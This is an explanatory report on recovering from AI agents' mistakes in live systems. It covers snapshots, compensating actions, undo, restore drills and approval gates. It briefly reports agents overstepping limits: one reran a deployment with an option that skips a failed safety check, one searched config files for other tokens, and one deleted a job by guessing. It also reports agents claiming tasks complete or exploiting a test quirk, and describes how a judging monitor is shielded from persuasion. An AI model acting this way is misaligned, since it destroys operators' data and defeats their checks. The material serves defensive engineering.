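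Yan's sandbox restored the files in all 20 tests of failed commands. But it restores files only when a command reports an error, and discards its copy of them when a command succeeds. The script that deleted 48,218 of a Windows developer's files could well have finished without an error, in which case this design would have discarded the copy the developer needed. Keeping each copy for a few days would fix this, but would take more storage.

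*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of snapshots by saving only the file blocks and memory that have changed, and by doing most of this work while the agent waits for the model's next response. The paper compares taking these snapshots after every command with exporting the full sandbox each time.

| Tasks | Added time, changes only | Added time, full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
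| Nine system administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tests | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |

These percentages aren't comparable with Yan's, because Yan timed a single command and Guo and colleagues timed whole tasks, including the wait for the model. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded sessions so that each method did the same work. The results come from only 25 tasks, and most of the Terminal-Bench ones made few changes to files. A faster model would also leave less waiting time in which to take snapshots without delaying the task. Still, an overhead of 1% to 3% is not much of a reason to let an agent work in a sandbox without snapshots.

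### Restoring the agent's context as well

After a rollback, an agent's context (the text the model works from) may still include changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the context and the workspace folder together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a short note on what went wrong. The system restores the files and context from that point, then adds the note.

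In one test, an agent had to repair a software library while leaving six deliberately faulty files unchanged. A wrong setting overwrote all six. An agent that continued from there made new faulty files that didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but lost the finished repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before the files were overwritten, kept its repairs and completed the task.

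Zhuang and colleagues raised the success rate of GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, from 62.2% to 87.8% across 82 engineering tasks. They then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files did worse than not rewinding, presumably because the agent then works from a history that doesn't match the disk. The note matters nearly as much, because without it the agent can repeat the same mistake.

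The improvement may be smaller in ordinary work. The researchers built these 82 tasks themselves, and after each failed submission the agent received a message naming the first requirement it had missed. An agent that damages a live system often gets no such message. On the existing Terminal-Bench tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

### What a workspace snapshot leaves out

A workspace snapshot contains the files in the sandbox and, in some systems, the running programs. A production database is usually on another machine, which the agent changes by sending requests over a network, so restoring the sandbox doesn't undo those changes. Zhuang and colleagues state that their system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, and Yan notes that an HTTP request, the kind most cloud platforms accept, cannot be "un-sent". Restoring a perfect snapshot of the PocketOS agent's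 workspace would have recovered the code but not the customer bookings.

Guo and colleagues do cover one kind of remote service, databases. Their system passes database commands through a program that saves the old values of any rows the agent changes and rejects commands it can't reverse. This added 3% to the completion time on 50 database tasks. The prototype handles only SQL, the standard language for database commands, and it guarantees consistency only if nobody else is changing the same data.

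Rolling back only the workspace can cause new mistakes. Suppose an agent uses Terraform to create a server, fails at a later step and rewinds its workspace, which includes Terraform's state file. The restored file doesn't list the server, so Terraform plans to create another while the first keeps running and adding to the bill. Grigorev got duplicate resources in much the same way, by running Terraform without its current state file. Keeping that file outside the workspace would prevent the mismatch, but removing the unwanted server would still take another request to the cloud platform.

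## Undoing and compensating for changes to live systems

Reversing a change to a live system usually requires another request to the platform that made the change, such as a request to delete a server that an agent created by mistake. This compensates for the change rather than restoring the exact earlier state. It keeps other people's later work, which loading an old copy would erase, but it also leaves traces of the mistake.

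### Sagas and refunds

The basic method comes from database research. A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. A long transaction delays shorter ones by tying up parts of the database, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of small transactions, which they called a saga. If the sequence can't finish, the database system runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed.

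Compensations run in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs each step *T*ᵢ with a compensation *C*ᵢ, and a failure at step *j* triggers *C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂ and so on back to *C*₁. Suppose an agent creates a network, a server inside it and a domain-name record pointing to the server, then fails at a fourth step. It should delete the record first, then the server, then the network. Deleting the network first would mean trying to remove something the server still needed.

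The failed step has no compensation in this scheme because a small database transaction that fails leaves nothing behind. But if the fourth request to a cloud platform timed out, the platform may have carried it out anyway, so the agent has to check before it starts compensating. Customers and other programs can also see each step as soon as it completes, and may act on it before the compensation runs.

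Compensating for a change still leaves some effects behind. Suppose an agent charges the wrong customer $40 and the shop refunds it. The refund may take several days, and the customer's bank statement will show both transactions. If the charge overdrew the account, the customer may owe the bank a fee. The shop may not get back the fee it paid to process the sale. The customer has also received an email about an order they never placed, and if the warehouse acted on that order, a parcel may be on its way. Class R2 requires the shop to have accepted all these effects in advance.

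Deletions are harder to compensate for than payments, because recreating a deleted volume produces an empty disk. After a soft delete, an agent can compensate by requesting a restore before the retention window ends.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server whose administrators could undo their own mistakes, such as a badly configured spam filter. The administrator first rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake, then repairs the fault in any way that works. Finally, the system replays everything users did and all the mail that arrived since the snapshot, this time on the repaired server.

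The replay works because a program in front of the server records what each user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the server did in response. Replaying the server's actions would only reproduce the faulty results.

Replay can change things people have already seen. A message that someone read yesterday may disappear because the repaired filter now rejects it. The system compensates by putting an explanation and an apology in the user's mailbox. If a user had moved a message to a folder that no longer exists, the system recreates the folder under "Lost&Found". It doesn't compensate for changes to messages nobody had opened, since those changes are usually what the repair was meant to make.

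Rejected mail was harder to handle because a sender who has received a final failure notice may have already resent the message or phoned instead. The system therefore doesn't deliver that mail during a replay. To allow time for repairs, Brown and Patterson delayed the final notice, typically by four hours, and immediately sent a provisional one to tell the sender that the server would keep trying to deliver the message. An administrator who fixed the fault in that time could still deliver the mail normally.

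In tests with simulated traffic from 10,000 users, the system added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to typical mail sessions, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of recorded requests. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mostly because the storage couldn't return to an old snapshot without destroying the newer ones. Replay ran at about 1.3 times the speed of peak traffic, so replaying half an hour of busy mail would take about 23 minutes.

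The design suits a service that people use through a small set of well-defined requests. Brown and Patterson needed only 13 kinds of request for email, and the email-specific half of the software took about two months of one person's work. An agent with a command line and a cloud credential can send thousands of kinds, and somebody would have to define how to replay and compensate for each one that matters.

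### STRATUS: repairs that have to prove themselves

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses four agents to detect cloud failures, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. A fixed program rather than a language model decides which agent runs next, and only the repair and undo agents can change the system.

The system judges each repair by a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

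The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Each attempt at a repair then follows the same procedure:

1. **Checkpoint.** The repair agent records the state of the system.
2. **Execute.** It runs its planned commands, up to a limit of 20.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the system is still running and its severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them.

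STRATUS records the agent's changes in a stack and undoes the newest first. Each entry holds a command, the resource it changed and that resource's earlier state. The order matters if, for example, the agent edits the settings of one service twice. Undoing the second edit restores the middle version, and undoing the first then restores the original. In the opposite order, the service would end up with the middle version. Undoing changes is easier because STRATUS runs on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for operating cloud software. Users describe the state they want, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system until it matches, so the undo agent can just request the recorded state.

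STRATUS blocks any command it can't undo, and sometimes substitutes a recoverable one. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. The agent also can't delete a namespace, the Kubernetes unit that groups a service's resources. Where possible, it must simulate a command before running it.

The 20-command limit keeps each attempt small enough to reverse. Chen and colleagues chose it after varying the number of steps an agent could take on a problem. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, STRATUS solved no problems when limited to three steps and about 54% when limited to ten. Success rates levelled off after about 15 steps.

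#### Why severity stays at or below its starting level

Besides the command limit, the guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the checkpointed state exactly. Let *b* be the severity when STRATUS detects the failure. Reading logs doesn't change the severity, so the first repair starts at *b*. Each repair either commits, which requires a severity no higher than when it started, or aborts, and undo restores the state it started from. The severity is therefore at or below *b* after every attempt.

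In one of the paper's examples, a service has a severity of 15. The agent shuts down its running copies, installs a faulty version of the software and starts three copies again. Severity rises to 24 and then 30. Because 30 is higher than 15, STRATUS aborts and the undo agent brings the severity back to 15. The agent can then try something else without having made the problem harder.

The guarantee covers only the moments between attempts. The paper calls the intermediate values of 24 and 30 hidden because the other agents cannot see them, but customers of a real service would experience them. The proof also assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime. The lock restricts only STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer, a deployment pipeline or a new hardware fault could raise the severity at any time.

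Exact undo is the more demanding assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside services are still difficult to reverse. The severity score also doesn't count lost data. If an agent cleared a full-disk alert by emptying a table of old orders, and no new alert followed, the severity would fall and STRATUS would commit the change. An organisation using this method for databases would need to add checks to the score, such as a count of rows in important tables.

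Letting only one agent write at a time also slows the work. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, had agents make connected changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Running the agents in parallel cut the time by about 40% but caused errors, because agents overwrote a shared file or relied on code that another had removed. Once the plan accounted for what each agent read and wrote, the agents succeeded and were still 1.23 times as fast as when they worked one after another. Parallel work also makes changes harder to undo, because reversing one agent's changes must not remove another's.

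#### What undo added

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, and then removed parts of the system.

| Version, with GPT-4o | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

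Retrying from wherever the last attempt ended solved only one more problem than not retrying. Failed repairs left the system in a worse state, so the next attempt had to deal with that as well as the original fault. There were so few problems that each is worth almost eight percentage points, and slightly raising the model's randomness setting lowered the full system's score to 51.3%. Even so, the difference between nine problems solved and three is large enough to take seriously.

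On ITBench, a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved half whether or not it could undo its changes. In eight, it exploited a quirk of the test, in which restarting the affected software removed the injected fault. A real configuration error would normally remain after a restart. Retrying did help, as STRATUS solved only 11.1% of the problems with a single attempt.

These are 2025 results with a model that was already dated, and a better model might find the right repair on its first attempt more often. That would reduce the benefit of retrying, though the agent would still need to undo failed attempts.

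### Newer models given a mistake to repair

More recent evidence comes from simulated customer-service and personal apps rather than cloud repair. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 mistakes agents made during ordinary tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. It then restored the situation just after each mistake and had 12 models continue from there. A full recovery meant correcting the mistake, finishing the task, damaging nothing else and, where there was a customer, saying what had gone wrong.

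The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% when given a description of the mistake and guidance on repairing it. It corrected the mistake more often than it fully recovered, in 21% of runs without help and 43% with guidance. Across all the models, telling a model that a mistake had occurred, or even which action was responsible, barely increased the number of corrections.

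These rates understate what the models can do, because 15 of the mistakes were impossible to fix and the researchers found no fix for another 57. With guidance, the best model fully recovered 54% of the time on the fixable mistakes in the customer-service and scripted-request tests. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, and none came from Anthropic, whose models were involved in most of the known data losses.

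The findings about deletion are the most discouraging for infrastructure. In the personal-app tests, agents with repair guidance had to restore a removed record in 60 runs and succeeded in two. Dokme and colleagues also examined a subset of cases to find when repair became impossible. In all nine where they could identify the exact moment, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible, so an agent that noticed immediately would still have been too late.

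The agent often finished the task without repairing the damage. Of 84 runs that passed the personal-app tests, 40 left the original mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment. An organisation that checks only whether its agent completed the job would miss these mistakes.

### Software that runs the compensations

If models don't reliably repair their mistakes, other software can track what to reverse, but few research systems do this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only revert a stored memory or compensate for a half-finished task. Reversing an effect outside the agent is rarer still, according to the survey. Because the survey is about agents' memory,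 it doesn't show how many commercial cloud tools have an undo.

SagaLLM applies the saga to groups of agents. In Chang and Geng's travel example, if a booking fails, the system cancels the flights, hotels and trains that the agents have already booked, though any airline cancellation fee must still be paid. The system records what each step did, how to reverse it and which later steps depend on it, so that it can cancel only what the failure affects.

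The tests of SagaLLM, from March 2025, were planning exercises. In one, a family had to cook and eat Thanksgiving dinner by 6 p.m. after a relative's flight was delayed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM addresses such errors by storing the constraints outside the model and having separate agents check the plan against them. Such exercises can show whether a plan stays consistent, but they provide little evidence about whether cancellations work.

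*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) leaves planning to the agent and uses ordinary code to manage recovery. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then queries a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it works back through the log, runs the compensation for each completed call, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and reports to the agent what it has reversed. Developers can specify these pairs in the agent's settings or in a tool's description. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to find them, which brings back some of the unreliability RAC is meant to remove.

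Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with ordinary agents on three problems whose instructions didn't mention what would go wrong. Each system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had three attempts.

| What goes wrong | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
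| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is the best test of compensation because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. In a repeat with the more capable GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed all three attempts. The paper attributes the drop to the model making things up.

Three attempts per problem are too few for a firm ranking. The researchers also wrote the new problems themselves and had to modify SagaLLM's published code to make it run. Two tables in their paper give different results for one of the older problems, with RAC solving it three times out of three in one table and once in the other.

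Compensation can itself cause damage. In an extra test without limits on its use of the model, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a simulation this wastes computing time, but on a real booking site each cancellation could carry a fee. Compensating tools therefore need usage limits, like any other tool that makes changes.

Another problem is that RAC assumes a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that an agent wouldn't stop whenever it did something like print text, which can't be undone, but they acknowledge that the rule needs more work. It is the wrong default for infrastructure, because the tools without a compensation include those that permanently delete volumes. During a rollback, RAC would skip such a deletion as if there were nothing to reverse.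 STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo, and Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats unrecognised calls as irreversible. Either rule is safer for an agent with access to production, but causes more interruptions.

### How a restored agent can repeat an action

An agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may repeat an action it has already taken on another system. Suppose an agent saves its progress at 10:00, refunds a customer at 10:01 and crashes at 10:02. Its operator restores the 10:00 checkpoint. The agent's context now contains the refund request but no record of the refund, so the agent refunds the customer again.

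Saving checkpoints more often only narrows the gap between an action and its record. The agent could instead mark the refund as done just before sending it, but if it crashed between the two steps, the restored agent would treat the refund as sent even though the customer had received nothing. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) therefore concludes that no ordering of the action and the checkpoint can keep the two consistent by itself.

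Mraz and colleagues note that the program coordinating several agents can also restore its own list of finished tasks, but doing so does not change an outside system's records.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. If the service receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result without acting again. Agents complicate this because a language model might change the request's wording, amount or key after a restore. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that such differences let repeated actions get past duplicate detection.

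The key should therefore come from outside the model. Mraz and colleagues propose deriving it from a fixed identifier for the task, so that a restored agent sends the same key whatever else it writes. They would also log every model output and tool response, and replay these to the restored agent up to the point of failure instead of letting it decide again. They present this as a direction for research and didn't test it. In the refund example, the program would have to log the request before sending it and the result when it arrived. If the log contained a request with no result, the program would resend that request with its original key.

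Not every cloud platform accepts such keys, and a service that does may not store them forever. Without a valid key, the program restoring the agent should check the outside system for what has already happened before letting the agent continue. For a refund, it would search the payment records for the order number. For a new server, it would look for one tagged with the task's identifier, which the agent's tools would have to attach to everything they create.

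## Restoring data without losing later work

Restoring data can erase newer work, because other people have usually kept working since the agent's mistake. HYCU, which sells backup software, gives an example in its blog post *AI Resilience Part 5*. An agent wrongly downgrades a large sale in a company's customer records. The sales forecast recalculates, and another program moves staff to different projects. The sales team discovers the mistake an hour later, but by then a salesperson has added notes from an important customer meeting. Restoring the old record could erase those notes, while correcting only the sale could leave the forecast and the staffing plan wrong.

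Returning a system to its earlier state is therefore different from recovering from the mistake. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on recording changes to data, discusses selective undo, which aims for the state that would exist if the mistaken operation had never happened but all the later ones had. Deleting the operation from the history isn't enough, because later operations may depend on it. In HYCU's example, the forecast depends on the downgrade, although the meeting notes don't.

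### Tests with files, Git and a small database

Waghmare and Sufi tested how well simple undo methods preserve later work. In their file tests, an agent edited a private text file, and the researchers then tried to remove the edit in three ways: restoring the whole file from a saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and attempting a three-way merge. The merge treats any difference between the agent's version and the current version as later work, and applies that difference to the saved copy.

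| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | File left alone | File left alone |

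Each result was the same in all four versions of the test file. Where the table lists "file left alone", the agent's mistake is still there and a person has to decide what to do. That is slower than an automatic restore, but nobody loses anything in the meantime.

The Git tests found a worse failure. After the agent committed a change, a contributor committed another. The documented undo moves the project back by one commit, so it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. The contributor's file was still on disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest blocked the undo. In another test, the agent committed while Git was partway through merging two lines of work. The undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress, so the next commit would have looked like an ordinary commit rather than a merge.

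The remaining tests used SQLite, a database program. The agent created a table, and someone then added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. Afterwards the database matched its original state, so a check that only compared the two states would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a restore test should separately measure whether the mistake is gone and whether later work survives.

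A conditional update, which writes the old value back only if the row still contains the value the agent wrote, did better. It restored the agent's row when someone had edited a different row, and left the newer value in place when someone had changed the same row. In related tests with three browsers, whether unsaved text returned after a tab closed depended on the browser, how the page stored drafts and how the user reopened the tab.

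All these tests used small, invented files and databases, and the later change was always complete before recovery began. On a live system, a colleague could save a change between the check and the restore. A database can prevent this for a single row by checking and writing in one step, but a script that checks a file and then replaces it could overwrite a change saved in between.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 300 tasks. In each task, an agent changed its own settings, tools or files, and a second, legitimate change followed. The system then had to undo only the first change.

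| Method | Later change in another part of the system | Later change to another item in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values the agent touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run a recovery program written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the design, since restoring a full snapshot always removes any later changes. The 159 is more informative. Restoring only the touched values failed almost half the time when the later change was nearby, such as another item added to the same list. Sah and colleagues report that the paper's own method, model-written programs, never succeeded where the simpler method failed. None of these changes happened at the same time.

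### An incident procedure

Suppose an agent at the mug shop is supposed to update product descriptions, but at 10:00 it moves the decimal point in every price. Staff notice at 11:30. By then 75 orders have arrived and a colleague has changed several prices on purpose. Returning the database to 09:59 would fix the prices and delete the orders. A safer procedure has six steps:

1. **Stop the agent.** Staff revoke its credential as well as closing its session, because a script it started may still be running. They also pause any automatic clean-up that could delete old copies.
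2. **Preserve the logs and the damaged data.** They save the agent's transcript, the platform's audit log, the database's change log and a copy of the database as it now stands. That copy is easy to forget because it contains the wrong prices, but it also contains the 75 orders.
3. **Restore beside the live system.** They load the 09:59 state into a new database and leave the live one alone.
4. **Compare.** For each product, they look at the price before the mistake, the price the agent wrote and the price now.
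5. **Merge.** They write back the old price only where the agent's price is still there, and a person decides the unclear cases.
6. **Switch over.** If the live database is still usable, they merge into it and don't need to switch. If it is gone or badly damaged, they add the later work to the restored copy, briefly stop new changes, and connect the shop's website to that copy.

Audit logging has to be in place before the incident. Ding and colleagues point out that a rollback uses information recorded when the agent acted, so a system that didn't record it can't reliably work out later what to repair.

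Some platforms already restore to a separate database. In Amazon RDS, point-in-time recovery creates a new database without modifying the source, according to AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS*. Similarly, financial firms in the European Union that restore backups using their own systems must use systems that are not directly connected to the main one, according to *DORA038*, an answer from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions regulator.

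The restored copy must not be able to email customers or charge cards. A copy of a live shop may contain unsent messages and unfinished payments, and its ordinary background jobs could start processing them as soon as it runs.

The comparison in the fourth step might look like this:

| Product | Price at 09:59 | Agent's price | Price now | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mug | $12.00 | $1.20 | $1.20 | Restore $12.00 |
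| Striped mug | $14.00 | $1.40 | $15.00 | Keep $15.00, which a colleague set |
| Travel mug | Not on sale | None | $18.00 | Keep it, because a colleague added it later |
| Chipped mug | $10.00 | $1.00 | Deleted | Ask whoever deleted it |

The comparison could be wrong if a colleague had deliberately set the plain mug to $1.20 for a sale, since that price would look like the agent's. The change log would show this because it records each write separately.

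The orders are harder to deal with, because customers bought mugs at a tenth of the price. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that repairs a hacked computer by undoing the intruder's changes while keeping legitimate users' actions. It relies on a history of actions recorded during normal operation. No such history can show how many customers would have bought the mugs at full price, so selective undo has no definite answer for the orders. The shop has to decide whether to honour them, cancel them or ask the customers.

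An agent may need more than its code restored to finish the original task. *Returning to Development States* (2026) stopped a coding task partway through, after it had changed both code and a database, and had new agents continue from different starting points. Agents given only the code changes from Git failed all five runs, while those given a full snapshot of the machine succeeded in four of five. In the fifth, the snapshot restored the database correctly, but the agent declared the task complete without applying the last migration. A restored agent therefore also needs a list of the remaining work.

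### Atlassian and GitLab

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, had to restore data deleted from databases that other customers were still using. On 5 April 2022, a script meant to remove an old app deleted 883 whole customer sites in 23 minutes (Atlassian, 2022). No AI agent was involved. The team that requested the deletion had supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the app's, and the API accepted either kind without warning.

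Atlassian could return any of its data stores to an earlier moment, but each store held many customers' data. Rolling back a whole store would have erased recent work by customers whose sites were unaffected, so engineers had to extract the deleted records and restore them separately. Restorations took up to 14 days, and the slowest missed the company's recovery time objective (RTO). Atlassian met its one-hour recovery point objective (RPO) and ultimately lost no more than five minutes of data, although it had initially restored some databases for 57 customers to an earlier point than intended.

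Much of the delay came from changed identifiers. The engineers first created a new site, with a new identifier, to replace each deleted one. Other systems and outside apps still had the old identifiers in their records, so someone had to update those records. This method had about 70 steps and took around 48 hours for a batch of sites. A later method reused the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours.

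In 2017, GitLab lost several hours of records from its main database. A database usually numbers new records in sequence, and restoring an earlier copy also returns the sequence to an earlier number. A new project could then receive the number of a lost one, and old links would lead to the wrong project. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), engineers moved every sequence forward by 100,000 to prevent this. A restore should preserve the identifiers of restored records without letting new records reuse those of lost ones.

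GitLab's loss began when an engineer, trying to repair a replica late at night, deleted the database folder on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. The company then found that its recovery methods had failed or didn't apply:

- The replica was already empty because engineers had wiped it in order to rebuild it.
- The bucket for daily backups was also empty. The backup program was for PostgreSQL 9.2 and the database ran version 9.6, so each backup stopped with an error.
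- The program sent emails about these errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them.
- Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers, because the company assumed its other backups were enough.

An engineer had made the best remaining copy about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data. The copy was on cheap disks limited to about 60 megabits per second, and moving it took around 18 hours. GitLab estimates that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. It recreated basic versions of some projects from their code, which it stored separately, but their issues were gone.

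The copy also lacked webhooks, the automatic messages GitLab sends to customers' other systems when something changes. Engineers routinely remove them from test copies so that a test can't trigger them. The engineers therefore had to load a second copy of the snapshot, recover the webhooks from it, and import them.

Anyone who had tried to restore a daily backup would have found the bucket empty. Nobody had tried because, according to the post-mortem, nobody was responsible for testing restores. Google recommends an alert that goes off when a recovery process stops reporting success. That would have worked better here than error emails, because a missing report would have set off the alert.

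### What rehearsal did for Google

Google's recovery of the lost Google Music tracks in March 2012 went much better, partly because the tape team had taken part in the company's annual disaster exercise a few weeks earlier. Google had estimated that the restore would take two days, but the tracks on tape came back in just under seven. The recovery took five of those days, and the music team spent the other two on an unrelated failure.

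The team had to restore 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) from more than 5,000 tapes stored at other sites. The tape software couldn't handle a restore that large, so engineers split it into 5,475 jobs and wrote a program to submit them. A person typing in one job a minute would have needed more than three days. The vendor then left 1,862 tapes out of the delivery, and 17 others were faulty. Technicians had learned from the exercises that loading thousands of tapes by hand was hundreds of times faster than using the tape library's robots.

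Google had simulated similar losses many times before Gmail lost data in 2011, and it restored all the affected accounts within several hours of its initial estimate. Rehearsal seems to help most when it resembles the real event. Atlassian also tested its backups regularly, but it had practised restoring one data store or a few sites, never hundreds of sites at once.

### Measuring recovery time in a drill

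A restore drill can show whether an organisation is likely to meet its RTO. The time to copy the data is easy to estimate. At 200 MB per second, 2 TB takes

2,000,000 MB ÷ 200 MB per second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

and that is before anyone has checked the data. At the speed of GitLab's disks in 2017, the same copy would take about three days.

Suppose a company with a 2 TB database has an RTO of four hours and records these times in a drill:

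| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Find the cause and get permission to restore | 30 minutes |
| Start a new database server | 15 minutes |
| Copy the data | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Replay the change log | 40 minutes |
| Check the data | 1 hour |
| Merge later work and switch over | 30 minutes |
| **Total** | **5 hours 42 minutes** |

The company misses its RTO by 1 hour 42 minutes. Doubling the copying speed would save only about 83 minutes, so the company would also have to shorten another step, perhaps by writing the data checks in advance and running them automatically. A real incident could take longer, because people in a drill already know that something is wrong.

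The drill can also measure data loss. A program writes a timestamped record to the database every minute, and the newest one in the restored copy shows how much recent work is missing. To test whether later work survives, staff can make a few known changes after the simulated mistake and look for them at the end of the drill. Google would also check whether the company has enough machines for the restore, whether staff can follow its progress, and whether it depends on anything outside the company's control, such as a storage site that closes at night.

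The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to run appropriate tests, at least once a year, on all systems that support critical or important functions. The testers must be independent but may be employees, and the smallest firms are exempt. The rule covers many kinds of testing, including restores. A year is a long interval for a database that an agent can change every day. Google advises automating restore tests and running them continuously, which is practical for loading a backup and checking it. A full drill with people might be held a few times a year, and again after any major change to the database or the agent's permissions.

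### Who can start a restore

Someone has to be able to start the procedure at any hour. That person needs permission to read the backups and create a new database, and the company should store the credential for this where an agent can't find it. An engineer can explain that a full rollback would take one hour and a careful merge five, but the shop's owner should decide how much later work to give up. If the owner might be unreachable, the company should name a deputy in advance or agree on a rule, such as never discarding paid orders.

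An agent could safely be allowed to restore a backup into a new database, as long as it can't replace the live one. It could then do the slow copying while people decide what to merge.

Operators should keep the list of people to contact outside the systems that might fail. When Atlassian's script deleted customer sites, it also deleted the contact details of their administrators. Most affected customers couldn't use the normal support form because it required the address of a working site. Atlassian took days to assemble a reliable list of contacts. It later used more than 450 support engineers to check restored sites before handing them back.

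For each resource in its inventory, an organisation should record whether its own staff can restore it or only the provider can. If only the provider can, the provider's response time counts towards the RTO. An organisation can't practise restoring a copy that only its provider can see, like those that saved Grigorev and Crane, so its plan should assume that no such copy exists.

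## Deciding which actions need approval

When an organisation can't count on having a usable copy to restore from, its remaining protection is to stop harmful actions before they run. An approval gate holds an action until a person or a rule allows it. Holding every action would make an agent pointless, so the organisation has to choose which ones a person should review.

### How a gate handles a request

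Suppose the mug shop's agent wants to drop a database table called "old_orders". A gate could handle the request in four steps:

1. **Intercept the call.** The agent's request goes to a separate program instead of the database.
2. **Find its class.** The program checks the tool, the resource and the arguments. A tool that can run any database command starts at R4 (irreversible). Dropping a table matches no rule for a safer form, so the call stays at R4.
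3. **Confirm any required copy.** The shop may have recorded that dropping a table counts as R3 (hard to recover) if there is a fresh copy that the agent can't delete. Unless the platform confirms that copy, the call remains R4.
4. **Allow, ask or refuse.** The program applies the shop's policy for that class. If the policy is to ask, staff receive a request, and the program sends the command only if they agree.

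By default, Waghmare and Sufi's gate sends any call classed R2 to R4 to a person for approval. It leaves R0 and R1 calls to the permission rules in the agent's own software, which may still prompt a person. An organisation can also set the gate to refuse high classes outright. This is better for actions the agent never needs to take, such as deleting a production volume, because nobody can then approve them by mistake.

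Besides allowing or refusing an action, a gate can pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back a completed effect (Tallam, 2026, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*). Some of these would spare staff a decision. For instance, a gate could turn a permanent deletion into a soft delete, or defer a database change until the backup has finished.

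### Why the check belongs outside the model

Written instructions leave the decision to the model, and they did not stop the agents at PocketOS and SaaStr. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar behaviour from the company's internal incident log. After a deployment command failed a safety check, one agent reran it with an option that skips the check. Another agent got an authentication error and searched configuration files for other tokens. A third, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

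Anthropic's gate, called auto mode, uses a second language model to judge the agent's actions. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the gate was worse at catching unwanted actions when the model also received the explanations and the tools' output.

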